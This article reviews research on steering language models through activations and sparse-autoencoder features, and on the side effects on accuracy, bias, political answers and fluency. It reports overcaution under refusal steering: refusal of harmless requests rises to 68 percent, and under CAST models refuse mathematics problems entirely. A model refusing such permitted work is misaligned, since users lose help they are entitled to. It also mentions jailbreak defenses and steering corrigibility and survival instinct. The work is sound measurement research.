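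That is reassuring about this SAE, but it doesn't show that splicing is harmless in general, because O'Brien and colleagues picked layer 6 after finding that the SAE's training loss was far lower there than at the other layers they tried. They also don't report the rise in next-token loss, which would have shown how many nats correspond to a one-point drop in accuracy.

### Asking for a style

Goodfire's Auto Steer tool takes a description of a behavior in ordinary language. It generates texts with and without the behavior, finds SAE features that distinguish the two sets, and returns a short list of features with values to set. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested the tool with 14 requests, such as being funny, concise, empathetic or misleading. Two Llama models reasoned in writing before answering 171 MMLU questions, three from each of the 57 subjects.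 GPT-4o-mini graded each response from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well it showed the requested style.

| Model and method | Style | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, no request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama-8B, request in the prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| Llama-8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama-8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama-70B, no request | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
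| Llama-70B, request in the prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama-70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Llama-70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Asking for the style in the prompt did not reduce accuracy, but it changed the style very little. Auto Steer changed the style more but reduced accuracy by 18 points on the small model and 12 on the large one. Combining Auto Steer with the prompt request recovered some of that accuracy.

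Accuracy varied widely between styles, which the averages don't show. On Llama-8B, it stayed near 61 percent when Auto Steer made the model concise, diplomatic or persuasive, but fell to 33 percent for emotional, 32 percent for humorous and 25 percent for educational styles. Exam answers are already formal and analytical, so a similar style requires little change. Sprejer and colleagues nevertheless attribute the losses more to the steering mechanism than to the styles, because prompting for the same styles did not cause similar losses.

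The tests used only the tool's default strength. A weaker setting might have kept most of the style with a smaller loss on the test questions, and the default may have been too strong for the smaller model. With 171 questions, the standard error for a single style is almost 4 points, so small differences between styles could be due to chance.

### Fluency as the reported cost

Many steering papers report only coherence, meaning whether the altered model's text still reads well. A grader model can score coherence without an answer key, using the same text that tests the steering. In Sprejer and colleagues' data, the correlation between coherence and a correct answer for individual responses was 0.302 on Llama-8B and 0.307 on Llama-70B.

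A correlation of 0.30 means that coherence accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in whether a response is correct, so it is nearly useless for telling which answers to trust. Averages over many responses are more closely related. About 30 to 35 percent of responses with coherence near 1 were correct, compared with 70 to 90 percent of those with a score of 5. The correlation is low partly because each answer is either right or wrong. If half of all responses were incoherent and 35 percent of those were correct, while 70 percent of the coherent half were correct, the correlation would be only 0.35 even though the coherent responses were twice as accurate.

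Average coherence also ranked the methods in the same order as accuracy on both models, apart from a tie on Llama-70B. It was a less reliable guide to accuracy across styles. On Llama-8B, "humorous" steering had lower coherence than "educational" steering (1.4 against 1.7) but higher accuracy. Part of the relationship between coherence and accuracy comes from the scoring. Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it lacked a valid answer tag, and incoherent responses lacked one much more often. In some of these cases, the model may have been able to produce the correct answer but not in the required form.

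High coherence is therefore only weak evidence that a model is intact, although low coherence is good evidence of damage. O'Brien and colleagues describe their steered Phi-3 Mini as still coherent overall, even though its MMLU score had dropped by up to 33 points. If they had reported only fluency, the steering might have seemed to barely reduce performance.

### Steering only on dangerous prompts

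One could reply that a model doesn't need to be steered toward refusal while it is doing arithmetic. Haider (2026), in *GAPS*, objects that conventional steering adds the same vector at every step, whether or not the context calls for it. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) instead adjusts the strength to the input. Both papers tested their methods on toxic text, but several other studies have tested input-dependent steering on refusal.

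O'Brien and colleagues' own test used a classifier from the makers of Wild Guard to decide when to set feature 22373 to 12.

| Phi-3 Mini | Never steered | Always steered | Steered if judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Wild Guard requests refused | 58.3% | 96.0% | 85.9% |
| Safe Wild Guard requests refused | 6.0% | 68.4% | 9.1% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 36.0% | 66.2% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 35.6% | 84.7% |

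Conditional steering kept about three quarters of the gain in refusals of unsafe prompts and avoided nearly all the losses. The classifier may do worse on other prompts, because its training data was much like the test data. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that attackers can fool such classifiers.

In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared steering with and without a gate on two small Qwen3.5 models. Their method turns off features that support a harmful answer and briefly raises features that support refusal. The gate compares the prompt's SAE features with a pattern typical of harmful prompts. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the method raised refusals of disguised harmful requests from 4 percent to 64 percent without the gate and to 63 percent with it. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 50.0 percent to 45.4 percent without the gate, but only to 49.9 percent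 with it.

Ding and colleagues also counted how many multiple-choice answers changed, whether or not they were correct. Steering changed 26.4 percent of them without the gate and 0.1 percent with it. This count can reveal changes that don't show up in accuracy. On the 2-billion-parameter model, ungated steering changed 41.3 percent of the answers, yet MMLU-Pro accuracy went from 27.1 to 27.5 percent. New errors and lucky corrections canceled out, and many changes probably replaced one wrong answer with another. The count needs no answer key, though here it covers only 100 questions.

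A gate can also fail badly. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced a method called CAST, which adds a refusal vector only when a prompt's activations resemble those of harmful prompts. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, compared it with always adding a refusal vector and with their own method. Theirs multiplies the activation h by a learned matrix Δ:

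h′ = h + λΔh

They use the same kind of projection as AlphaEdit to build Δ so that Δh is almost zero for a sample of harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector for harmful ones. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. MATH is a set of competition problems.

| Method | Attacks refused | Safe XSTest requests answered | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.0% | 92.4% | 81% | 45% |
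| Refusal vector on every prompt | 100% | 4.0% | 65% | 37% |
| CAST | 80.6% | 90.0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 84% | 46% |

With CAST applied, all three models that Sheng and colleagues tried scored zero on both mathematics tests. They think CAST's rule misclassified the problems as harmful prompts and triggered refusals. XSTest, the usual check for over-refusal, did not reveal this failure, because the model still answered 90 percent of the safe requests. Conditional methods therefore need testing on many kinds of harmless text, including kinds that look nothing like a dangerous request.

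The good benchmark scores of conditional methods show that the gate stayed closed on exam questions, but they are little evidence of the model's abilities when the gate opens. If it opens by mistake on a medical question, the user gets the fully steered model. If the gate were always right, the developer could return a fixed refusal instead of steering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering on borderline prompts, where the classifier is unsure. The steered model would often have to answer these prompts usefully, so its accuracy with steering on would matter.

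Assogba and colleagues argue instead that always-on steering can work with better features. They say that O'Brien and colleagues used too few, and that an effective defense often takes tens to hundreds. They compare a harmful request alone with the same request inside a jailbreak prompt, and pick features whose strength on the request's own words changes consistently between the two. They then apply a fixed shift to those features on every prompt. In three of four models, MMLU scores stayed almost unchanged while the model became much safer.

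Tests separate from MMLU measured instruction following and fluency, and the main loss was in instruction following. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, fell roughly linearly as safety rose, while fluency often changed little. This loss may be hard to avoid, because a jailbreak is a set of instructions and the defense makes the model less likely to follow them.

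## Steering social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet: changes in untargeted behavior

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) adjusted 29 SAE features in the company's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet and measured both social bias and accuracy on the MMLU exam. At moderate steering strengths, accuracy hardly changed. Over the same range, steering a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the model's age-bias score by 13 percent, and steering a feature for opposition to abortion raised its share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points.

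When O'Brien and colleagues steered Phi-3 Mini toward refusal, it refused more harmless requests and also lost accuracy, so testing either one would have revealed a problem. Claude 3 Sonnet's answers about bias and politics, however, changed at steering strengths where a capability test shows almost no change.

### Twenty-nine features and one usable range

The features came from an SAE with about 34 million features, trained on Claude's residual stream. Anthropic mostly picked features whose descriptions concerned age, gender, ethnicity, disability, discrimination, political ideology or neutrality. An automated method wrote these descriptions from the texts on which each feature fires. The researchers steered on both question and answer tokens, and varied the strength (the "steering factor") from −20 to 20.

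The capability tests were MMLU and PubMedQA, which consists of questions about biomedical research. BBQ covers nine kinds of social bias with multiple-choice questions about people from different groups, and a biased model tends to pick the answer that fits a stereotype. Two more sets of multiple-choice questions, one on abortion and one on immigration, ask for opinions, so they have no answer key.

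For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy was highest at steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell steeply outside that range. The range was much the same for PubMedQA. In an example from the appendix to *Evaluating feature steering* (Durmus et al., 2024), Claude completed a sentence about a nurse at increasing settings of the gender-bias feature. At a factor of 5, it used "she" and commented on the convention. At 12, outside this range, it ignored the nurse and wrote about men who teach in elementary schools.

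Anthropic was surprised that unrelated features shared the same range. As with Phi-3 Mini, the loss of accuracy may depend mostly on how far the activations move, but Anthropic did not test random directions either.

### Flat accuracy, different answers

These are the changes that Anthropic reports within the range from −5 to 5:

| Feature | What changed | Change as the factor rose |
|---|---|---|
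| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias | +10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias | +13% |
| Opposition to abortion | Anti-abortion answers | +50 points |
| Opposition to abortion | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6 points |
| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration answers | +3.9 points |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | −47 points |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-immigration answers | from 25% to near 0 |
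| Political neutrality | Anti-abortion answers | from 32% to 50% |
| Political neutrality | Anti-immigration answers | +24 points |

The abortion feature changed answers about immigration more than five times as much as the feature about immigrants taking jobs did. Anthropic's explanation is that features are described by where they fire, which doesn't guarantee that adding a feature's direction elsewhere will have a matching effect. The description also doesn't show whether adding the direction will increase or decrease a bias, which may be why a feature for awareness of gender bias increased gender bias.

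Some of the changes were beneficial. Raising a "multiple perspectives" feature from 0 to 5 lowered age bias by 17 percent and disability bias by 7 percent without reducing accuracy on BBQ. The overall bias score, an average over nine kinds of bias, fell by only about 3 percent, so reporting it alone would hide most of the drop in age bias.

A capability score can stay flat because steering changes answers to exam questions less easily than answers to opinion questions. Suppose steering multiplies or divides the odds of an answer by e, about 2.7. On an opinion question where the model is evenly split, a shift toward one answer raises its probability from 50 to 73 percent. On a factual question the model gets right 95 percent of the time, the same shift raises accuracy to 98 percent if it favors the right answer and lowers it to 87 percent if it favors a wrong one. Over many exam questions,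 shifts in both directions mostly cancel, and average accuracy falls by about 2 points. On opinion questions about a single topic, the shifts may all go in the same direction.

The individual figures are imprecise because Anthropic estimated each probability from only 10 sampled answers per question, which caused visible fluctuations in the results. The tests also covered 261 combinations of 29 features and nine kinds of bias, so a few striking changes could have appeared by chance. The political shifts are much larger than the shifts in bias and less likely to be noise. All the tests were multiple-choice, so they don't show how much the model's ordinary conversation would change.

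Prompts had similar cross-topic effects. Durmus and colleagues told Claude to hold one of five views on abortion and then asked it about both topics:

| View in the prompt | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13% | 41% |
| Generally for abortion rights | 13% | 16% |
| Mixed feelings | 47% | 34% |
| Generally against abortion | 83% | 51% |
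| Strongly against abortion | 68% | 48% |

Anti-immigration answers differ by 35 points between the two "generally" prompts, which is more than the abortion feature moved them. Claude had probably learned that people who hold one of these views often hold the other. The spillover is still a side effect if nobody wanted it, but it is a weak reason to prefer prompting over steering.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) similarly found that steering made models easier to misuse, although it typically changed accuracy on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, by less than 5 points. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) examined steering intended to reduce refusals of harmless requests. The models kept their general abilities and still refused harmful requests in the standard test, but their resistance to deliberate misuse fell substantially.

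### How one safety behavior moves others

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured these effects across nine areas of behavior, using 18 datasets, five steering methods and three main models. They steered refusal, two kinds of bias and two kinds of hallucination (contradicting a supplied text and making up facts). After each intervention they also tested the areas they had not targeted, including reasoning, moral judgment, political views and social behaviors such as sycophancy (agreeing with users uncritically) and prolonging conversations unnecessarily.

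They summarize the unintended changes in a score they call entanglement:

entanglement = √( average of (score with steering − score without)² )

The average covers all datasets outside the targeted area. Squaring the changes keeps increases and decreases from canceling. If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, the ordinary average change is zero, but the entanglement is 10. Entanglement therefore measures how much the model changed, whether for better or worse.

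Entanglement was below 2 points for reasoning in every case. It was highest for social behaviors and for moral and political judgment, where it exceeded 10 points in Llama-3.1-8B and reached about 5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In the worst single case, a social behavior deteriorated by 76 points. These results agree with Anthropic's, though the reasoning figure may slightly understate the harm. One of the reasoning tests, GPQA, consists of expert-level questions that small models mostly can't answer, so their scores had little room to fall.

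Side effects also differed between models. Steering against hallucination moved political answers as much as 28 points to the left in one case and 25 points to the right in another. When Siu and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to stop contradicting supplied texts, Gemma's political answers moved left and Llama's moved right. One model's side effects are therefore a poor guide to another's, even when the method and goal are the same.

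Limiting KL divergence reduced the changes in untargeted behavior but did not prevent them. By default, Siu and colleagues rejected any layer and strength at which the average KL on ordinary instructions exceeded 0.1 nats. Entanglement often more than doubled without this limit, but the average entanglement figures above come from settings that satisfied it. They computed KL only at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its reply, and a tendency to flatter or a political leaning may not be visible there. Steering only on selected prompts also reduced entanglement in most cases, but it worked badly for bias because the bias questions resembled ordinary instructions and the steering switched on when it shouldn't have.

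Siu and colleagues also divide each intervention's effectiveness by its entanglement, but this ratio can mislead because it is high whenever entanglement is tiny. One method had a ratio of 8.4 for reducing bias in Qwen-2.5-7B, although no bias intervention in the study closed even a fifth of the gap to a perfect score.

### Eleven side effects in one number

Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods using a test suite they built, called SteerScope. Its 15 scores cover the intended effect, eleven side effects, how well steering carries over to other languages, and two aspects of how much it depends on its training data. The task is to make Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B include a given concept in its answers. GPT-4o-mini rates how clearly each answer expresses the concept, from 0 to 2.

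| Area | Side effects measured |
|---|---|
| Language | Fluency |
| Capability | Relevance to the instruction, IFEval, MMLU, SuperGLUE (language understanding), MATH |
| Safety and reliability | TruthfulQA, two BBQ bias scores, resistance to misuse, refusals of harmless requests |

Each side effect becomes a loss on a common scale:

d = ΔM / s

Here ΔM is the drop that steering causes in a score where higher is better, and s is the width of the scale, which is 2 for fluency and relevance and 1 for the rest. A fall of 0.4 in fluency is therefore a loss of 0.2, the same as a 20-point fall in MMLU accuracy. Yang and colleagues average each loss over the tested concepts and then combine them with equal weights:

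composite = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁) / 11

A composite of 0.10 means that the eleven measures got worse by an average of a tenth of their scales.

As a baseline, Yang and colleagues placed a short instruction for each concept, written by another language model, before the question. On both Gemma models, no activation method had a stronger effect than this prompt without a higher composite cost. A-PSR, which adds a learned direction at every layer with a strength that depends on the token, came close. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the small model and 1.30 on the large one, at composite costs of 0.11 and 0.12. Methods that train the intervention, as A-PSR does, generally did better than those that compute a direction from activation averages or take it from an SAE.

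The prompt isn't the best choice for every purpose. It works at only one strength, and some activation methods can produce a stronger effect if the user accepts the loss in performance. In a test on 50 concepts with English instructions, A-PSR raised the concept score on Gemma-2-9B by 1.41 points, compared with 1.08 for the prompt.

In the same test, A-PSR also raised an older summary score, the harmonic mean of concept expression, relevance and fluency, by 1.18, compared with 1.03 for the prompt. This advantage depends partly on what the score omits, because A-PSR no longer clearly beats the prompt when bias, mathematics and the other side effects are included.

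### What the composite hides

Because the composite averages signed losses, improvements offset harm. If five measures improve by 0.1, five get worse by 0.1 and one stays the same, the composite is zero. The root mean square that Siu and colleagues use would be 0.095 for the same changes. The signed average is suitable for judging whether the model is worse overall, and the root mean square for judging whether the intervention left the rest of its behavior unchanged.

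A large change in one measure also has little effect on the composite. If one of SteerScope's two bias scores worsened by 13 points, the composite would rise by 0.13/11, or about 0.012. A shift in political opinions would not change the composite, because none of the eleven measures covers them.

Equal weights are also a choice. They count social bias twice as much as mathematics, because BBQ contributes two of the eleven measures and mathematics contributes one. The measures also differ in how far a score can fall. A model that drops from 70 percent accuracy to guessing loses 0.45 on MMLU, where questions have four options, but only 0.20 on SteerScope's two-option version of TruthfulQA.

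Suppose one method lowers the MATH score by 0.30 and leaves the other ten measures unchanged, while another lowers all eleven by 0.03. Their composite drops are 0.027 and 0.030, so the method that badly damages mathematics ranks slightly better. If MATH had a weight of 0.2 instead of 1/11, the drops would be 0.060 and 0.030.

To test whether their main result depended on the weights, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights from each of three distributions and counted how often some other method had both a stronger effect and a lower composite cost than the prompt.

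| How the weights were spread | No method beat the prompt, Gemma-2-2B | No method beat the prompt, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100% | 100% |
| Every combination equally likely | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Mostly on a few measures | 88.6% | 92.1% |

The result about prompting therefore holds for anyone who cares about many side effects, but someone who cares about only one or two may well find an activation method that beats the prompt. The test also provides little evidence about how the activation methods compare with one another, which could depend more on the weights.

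When Yang and colleagues ranked the methods separately on each side effect, the rankings varied. Agreement between them was mixed on the small model and generally stronger on the large one. They suspect this is because the small model already failed many of the harder questions, which left less damage to detect. Rankings by refusals of harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others. This may be because a badly damaged model rambles instead of refusing, which would count as an improvement on that measure and lower the composite.

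Weak steering sometimes improved scores it was not meant to affect. On Gemma-2-2B, some methods slightly raised MMLU accuracy at low strengths. When Yang and colleagues reversed the steering direction, the gains disappeared or became losses, so a small disturbance alone doesn't explain them. The added concept presumably interacts with what MMLU tests. In a composite score, such gains can offset harm elsewhere.

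The performance loss also depends on the language of the prompts. HyperSteer, which uses a separate network to generate steering vectors from descriptions, had almost the same effect on Gemma-2-2B in English as it did on average in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. But the loss in relevance was 0.34 points in English and 0.72 in the other languages, on the 0-to-2 scale, and the loss in fluency was 0.16 and 0.45. On that model, 11 of the 13 methods with a substantial effect reduced relevance more in the other languages than in English. A composite score from English prompts would have understated the side effects for many users.

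All these results come from two models in one family. Most of the methods steered only at layer 20, which is about three quarters of the way through the small model and halfway through the large one.

### Predicting the side effects of a steering vector

If side effects were predictable, researchers would know before steering which behaviors to test. Ong and colleagues tried to predict them for the 67 behaviors they had measured in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

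Steering one behavior significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, depending on the model. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, while random directions moved scores by only about 0.007. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09 points. Ong and colleagues had chosen steering strengths that kept the text fluent. With few exceptions, the unsteered model's perplexity on the steered answers rose by no more than 20 percent, or 0.18 nats. Fluent text therefore didn't rule out changes in other behaviors, just as a flat MMLU score didn't in Claude.

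About 64 percent of the variance in the effects followed a single pattern, in which the model became more elaborate or more terse. But roughly half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged after Ong and colleagues removed that pattern.

The angle between two steering vectors, a measure of their similarity, does not reliably predict how steering toward one behavior will change the other. The angle is the same in both directions, but the side effects often differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26 percent had effects with opposite signs. The best measure of similarity explained at most 23 percent of the variation in side effects.

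Ong and colleagues' own method needs only ordinary, unsteered answers, between 1,288 and 2,039 per model:

1. Record the activations at the layer where steering will happen and at another layer four to five blocks later. Score every answer on all 67 behaviors.
2. For each behavior j, fit a linear probe r that predicts its score from the activation at the later layer.
3. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
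4. For a steering vector v, compute the predicted effect on behavior j as (Wv)·r.

W estimates what the added vector becomes at the later layer, and the probe estimates whether the result corresponds to more or less of the behavior. Because v and r have different roles, the prediction from A to B can differ from the prediction from B to A.

For the tenth of side effects with the largest predictions, the method got the direction right in 68 to 78 percent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction. Ong and colleagues report in their appendix that the plain angle between vectors got the direction right in 66 to 75 percent of its own top tenth, and the difference from the method was within the margin of error on all three models. This weakens the case for W, although they present the method's accuracy as a substantial improvement over simple baselines.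 However, the angle can't be used for behaviors that have no working steering vector, whereas the new method requires only a probe.

The method ranks a steering vector's side effects, from strongest suppression to strongest amplification, more accurately than the angle does. Its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.27–0.39, compared with 0.14–0.28 for the angle. These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviors per model that the probes could recognize reliably. With all 67 behaviors included, the method's correlation fell to 0.16–0.30.

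The prediction method also misses most of the large side effects. Its top tenth of predictions included only 18 to 23 percent of the largest tenth of measured effects, though it got the direction right for at least 90 percent of those. Ong and colleagues also took the five behaviors with the largest predictions for each vector and found that 25 to 34 percent were among the most strongly affected. A list of behaviors that usually change a lot did better, at 42 to 54 percent, but making such a list requires first steering the model in many other ways.

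The scores are also a weak point. The two judge models agreed closely, but a human rater's rankings met the researchers' standard for agreement on only four of the 15 behaviors checked.

### Predicting which SAE features steer cleanly

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested 300 SAE features in each of four models by adding each feature's direction to the activation at the last token of short Wikipedia passages. Duan measured consistency, meaning whether the feature pushed the next-token scores in the same direction in every passage, and spread, meaning the number of features in a later SAE that changed noticeably.

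The predictions came from a linear model that combined properties Duan could compute without steering. These included how closely a feature's direction resembles those of its nearest neighbors in the dictionary, which other features fire alongside it, and how strongly its direction would affect the next-token scores if it went straight to the output.

To test whether the predictions were useful, Duan used the linear model to pick features from a pool it had not been trained on, some predicted to steer cleanly and others messily, and steered with both groups on new passages. The last two columns compare the groups, with the clean group first. Spread in those columns is relative to the size of the feature's effect, so lower is better.

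| Model | Correlation, consistency | Correlation, spread | Consistency, clean vs. messy | Spread, clean vs. messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61 vs. 0.54 | 3.49 vs. 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.88 vs. 0.80 | 0.68 vs. 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.17 vs. 0.21 (not significant) | 0.43 vs. 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.22 vs. 0.21 (not significant) | 0.21 vs. 0.28 |

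The correlations are fairly strong, but choosing features this way improved both measures only in GPT-2 small. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced spread by about a quarter but did not measurably change consistency. Llama's consistency of 0.22 is also low, so even the "clean" features pushed its predictions in quite different directions from one passage to the next.

No single property best predicted side effects in every model. The best predictor was crowding among feature directions in GPT-2 small, the direct effect on the output for spread in Llama, and the length of the encoder vector in Gemma. When Duan switched Llama to an SAE four times as wide, the correlations persisted but the benefit moved from spread to consistency. Anyone using the method on a new SAE would therefore first have to steer with a few hundred of its features to fit the linear model and find out which kind of side effect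 it can predict.

The comparisons are small, with 25 to 32 features per group, and mostly use one steering strength. Duan also measured something very different from the behavior that Anthropic tested. Each intervention changed a single token position, and the model never wrote an answer. A feature could score well on both consistency and spread and still make the model's answers about age more biased, if it did so in the same way every time and through only a few later features.

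## Steering under a fixed limit on capability loss

Most researchers who steer a model pick a strength and then measure the capability loss. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, set the permitted loss first and looked for the strongest effect within it. With a limit of 1 percentage point on each of three benchmarks, no amount of steering stayed within the limit in 32 of 56 cases. Only 9 of the other 24 kept both their effect and their accuracy on new questions. With a 3-point limit, 40 of 55 did, but the steered models still lost an average of 10 points on GSM8K, which the limit didn't cover.

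Without a limit on capability loss, stronger steering can reduce both the quality of a model's answers and the intended effect. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors at strengths from 1 to 20. Coherence and relevance fell steadily as strength increased, while most behaviors peaked at a low or moderate strength and then weakened. Across all trials, steered answers scored 44 out of 100 for relevance, compared with about 80 for prompting alone.

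### Choosing a setting and freezing it

Raj tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on seven behaviors: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. The vectors come from contrastive activation addition (CAA), which averages the difference in activations between answers that show the behavior and opposite answers to the same questions. Raj steered every behavior both up and down, which makes 4 × 7 × 2 = 56 cases. Each case went through five steps:

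1. Choose the layer on behavior alone. Raj tried every layer, then searched nine layers around the best one more closely, and kept the one with the largest combined effect in both directions. The effect is the change in the probability of the behavior's answer, compared with its opposite.
2. At that layer, measure accuracy at four strengths on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag, with about 1,500 questions from each.
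3. For each benchmark k, compute L_k, the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in accuracy. A strength is acceptable if

   min L_k ≥ −ε

   where ε is the loss limit of 1, 3 or 5 points.
4. Take the acceptable strength with the largest effect, or leave the model unsteered if there is none.
5. Freeze the layer and strength, and repeat both kinds of test on new questions. The setting survives if the interval for its effect lies above zero and all three benchmarks stay within the limit again.

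Muhamed and colleagues used a simpler rule for unlearning, requiring each method to preserve 99 percent of the model's MMLU accuracy. Raj's rule is stricter because the whole interval has to stay within the limit. If a setting's true effect was to lower accuracy on one benchmark by 3 points, it would pass a 3-point limit on that benchmark only about one time in 40. The new questions also guard against settings that Raj selected because they scored well by chance.

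Choosing a layer only for its effect on behavior may use up more of the permitted capability loss than necessary, because a slightly less effective layer might do much less damage. Running three benchmarks at every layer would take a lot of compute, but *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) narrows the search by ranking layers by how far apart the two groups of training activations lie along the steering vector, relative to their spread. In multiple-choice tests, trying only the top three of 22 layers gave a median of 97 percent of the best achievable gain. Running the benchmarks on three layers would be practical.

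### What survived on new questions

| Loss limit | Cases with any steering | Kept effect and accuracy | Share of steered cases | Share of all 56 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

The effects on behavior mostly persisted on new questions. Across the 109 different settings that Raj selected, the average gain in probability was 12.5 points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 on new ones. At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 steered cases kept their effect, but only 9 stayed within the limit on all three benchmarks. At the 3-point limit, 48 of 55 kept their effect and 44 stayed within the limit.

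At the 1-point limit, 32 cases had no steering, partly because Raj tried only strengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 in each direction. A strength of 0.2 might have passed with a smaller effect. Four of Mistral's five steered cases survived at 1 point, and none of Llama 2's three did. At 3 points, survival was lowest for Mistral (8 of 14) and highest for Qwen (12 of 14).

A single frozen setting answers a narrower question than Yang and colleagues' SteerScope, which compares methods over their whole range of strengths.

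### Why a harmless intervention can fail a 1-point limit

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show how much a measured change in accuracy varies by chance. If a share p of N results flips, from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and both directions are equally likely, the variance of the change is

p / N

With 1,500 questions and 5 percent of results flipping, the standard error of the change in accuracy is √(0.05/1500), or 0.58 points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 1.1 points, each way. If accuracy stays the same, the lower end of the interval is −1.1 points and the intervention fails a 1-point limit. To pass, the steered model would have to get at least two more questions right than the original.

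The intervention also has to pass on all three benchmarks. The table applies the formula to an intervention that does no harm on average, using the new questions (1,500 each for MMLU and HellaSwag, 1,172 for ARC-Challenge) and treating the benchmarks as independent.

| Results that flip | Interval with 1,500 questions | Passes 1-point limit | Passes 3-point limit | Passes 5-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
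| 2% | ±0.7 points | 41% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 5% | ±1.1 points | 6% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | ±1.6 points | 1% | 82% | nearly 100% |
| 20% | ±2.3 points | under 1% | 34% | 95% |

In Raj's test, 37.5 percent of the steered cases stayed within the 1-point limit on new questions. A harmless intervention that flipped 2 percent of results would stay within it about as often, so the low rate is weak evidence that those settings did any damage. Raj also warns that the rate may partly reflect the conservative intervals. The 11 failures at the 3-point limit are harder to attribute to chance, unless steering flipped well over 5 percent of results.

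Some results flip even when the model is unchanged. When Kübler and colleagues reran Llama 3.1 8B with the same settings, 1.3 percent of results flipped because of rounding errors. Changing the serving software, the number of graphics cards or the type of card flipped 2.4 to 2.8 percent. By the same calculation, an unchanged model with flips at that rate would fail a 1-point limit more often than it passed.

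More questions help, but the number needed grows with the square of the precision. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculated how many questions it takes to have an 80 percent chance of confirming that two equally accurate models differ by less than a margin m:

N = (1.645 + 0.842)² p / m²

In Singh's study, compressing models to save memory typically flipped 14 percent of their MMLU results. At that rate, testing against a 3-point limit takes 962 questions, a 2-point limit 2,164, and a 1-point limit 8,656. If steering flips as many results as compression does, Raj's 1,500 MMLU questions are enough for the 3-point limit but far too few for the 1-point limit.

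Scoring a model on the probability it gives to the correct option could give more precision from the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this where the format allows it. In one of its examples, this cuts the variance of a single model's score by two thirds compared with counting only the most probable answer. However, the limit would then apply to average probability, and a 1-point loss in average probability isn't the same as a 1-point loss in accuracy.

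### Costs outside the protected benchmarks

Raj then tested the settings chosen under the 3-point limit on two measures that were not used to choose them. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, rose by an average of 6.63 percent, which corresponds to about 0.06 nats. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.24 points.

The GSM8K figure is imprecise because the test had only 64 questions, so each question is worth 1.6 points. If 20 percent of results flipped, the 95 percent interval for one setting would be about ±11 points. The interval was entirely below zero in 14 of the 56 cases and included zero in the rest. Chance alone would produce only one or two such decreases, so some of the loss is real. But all the cases used the same 64 questions, so their errors don't average out as they would in 56 separate tests.

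The 42 overlapping intervals don't show that those 42 settings were harmless. Singh distinguishes between failing to detect a loss and confirming that it is smaller than a stated margin. A short test can easily miss a real loss, and it cannot confirm that the loss is within the margin. Under Raj's rule for the protected benchmarks, a GSM8K interval of ±11 points would fail even the 5-point limit unless the steered model scored at least 6 points higher than the original.

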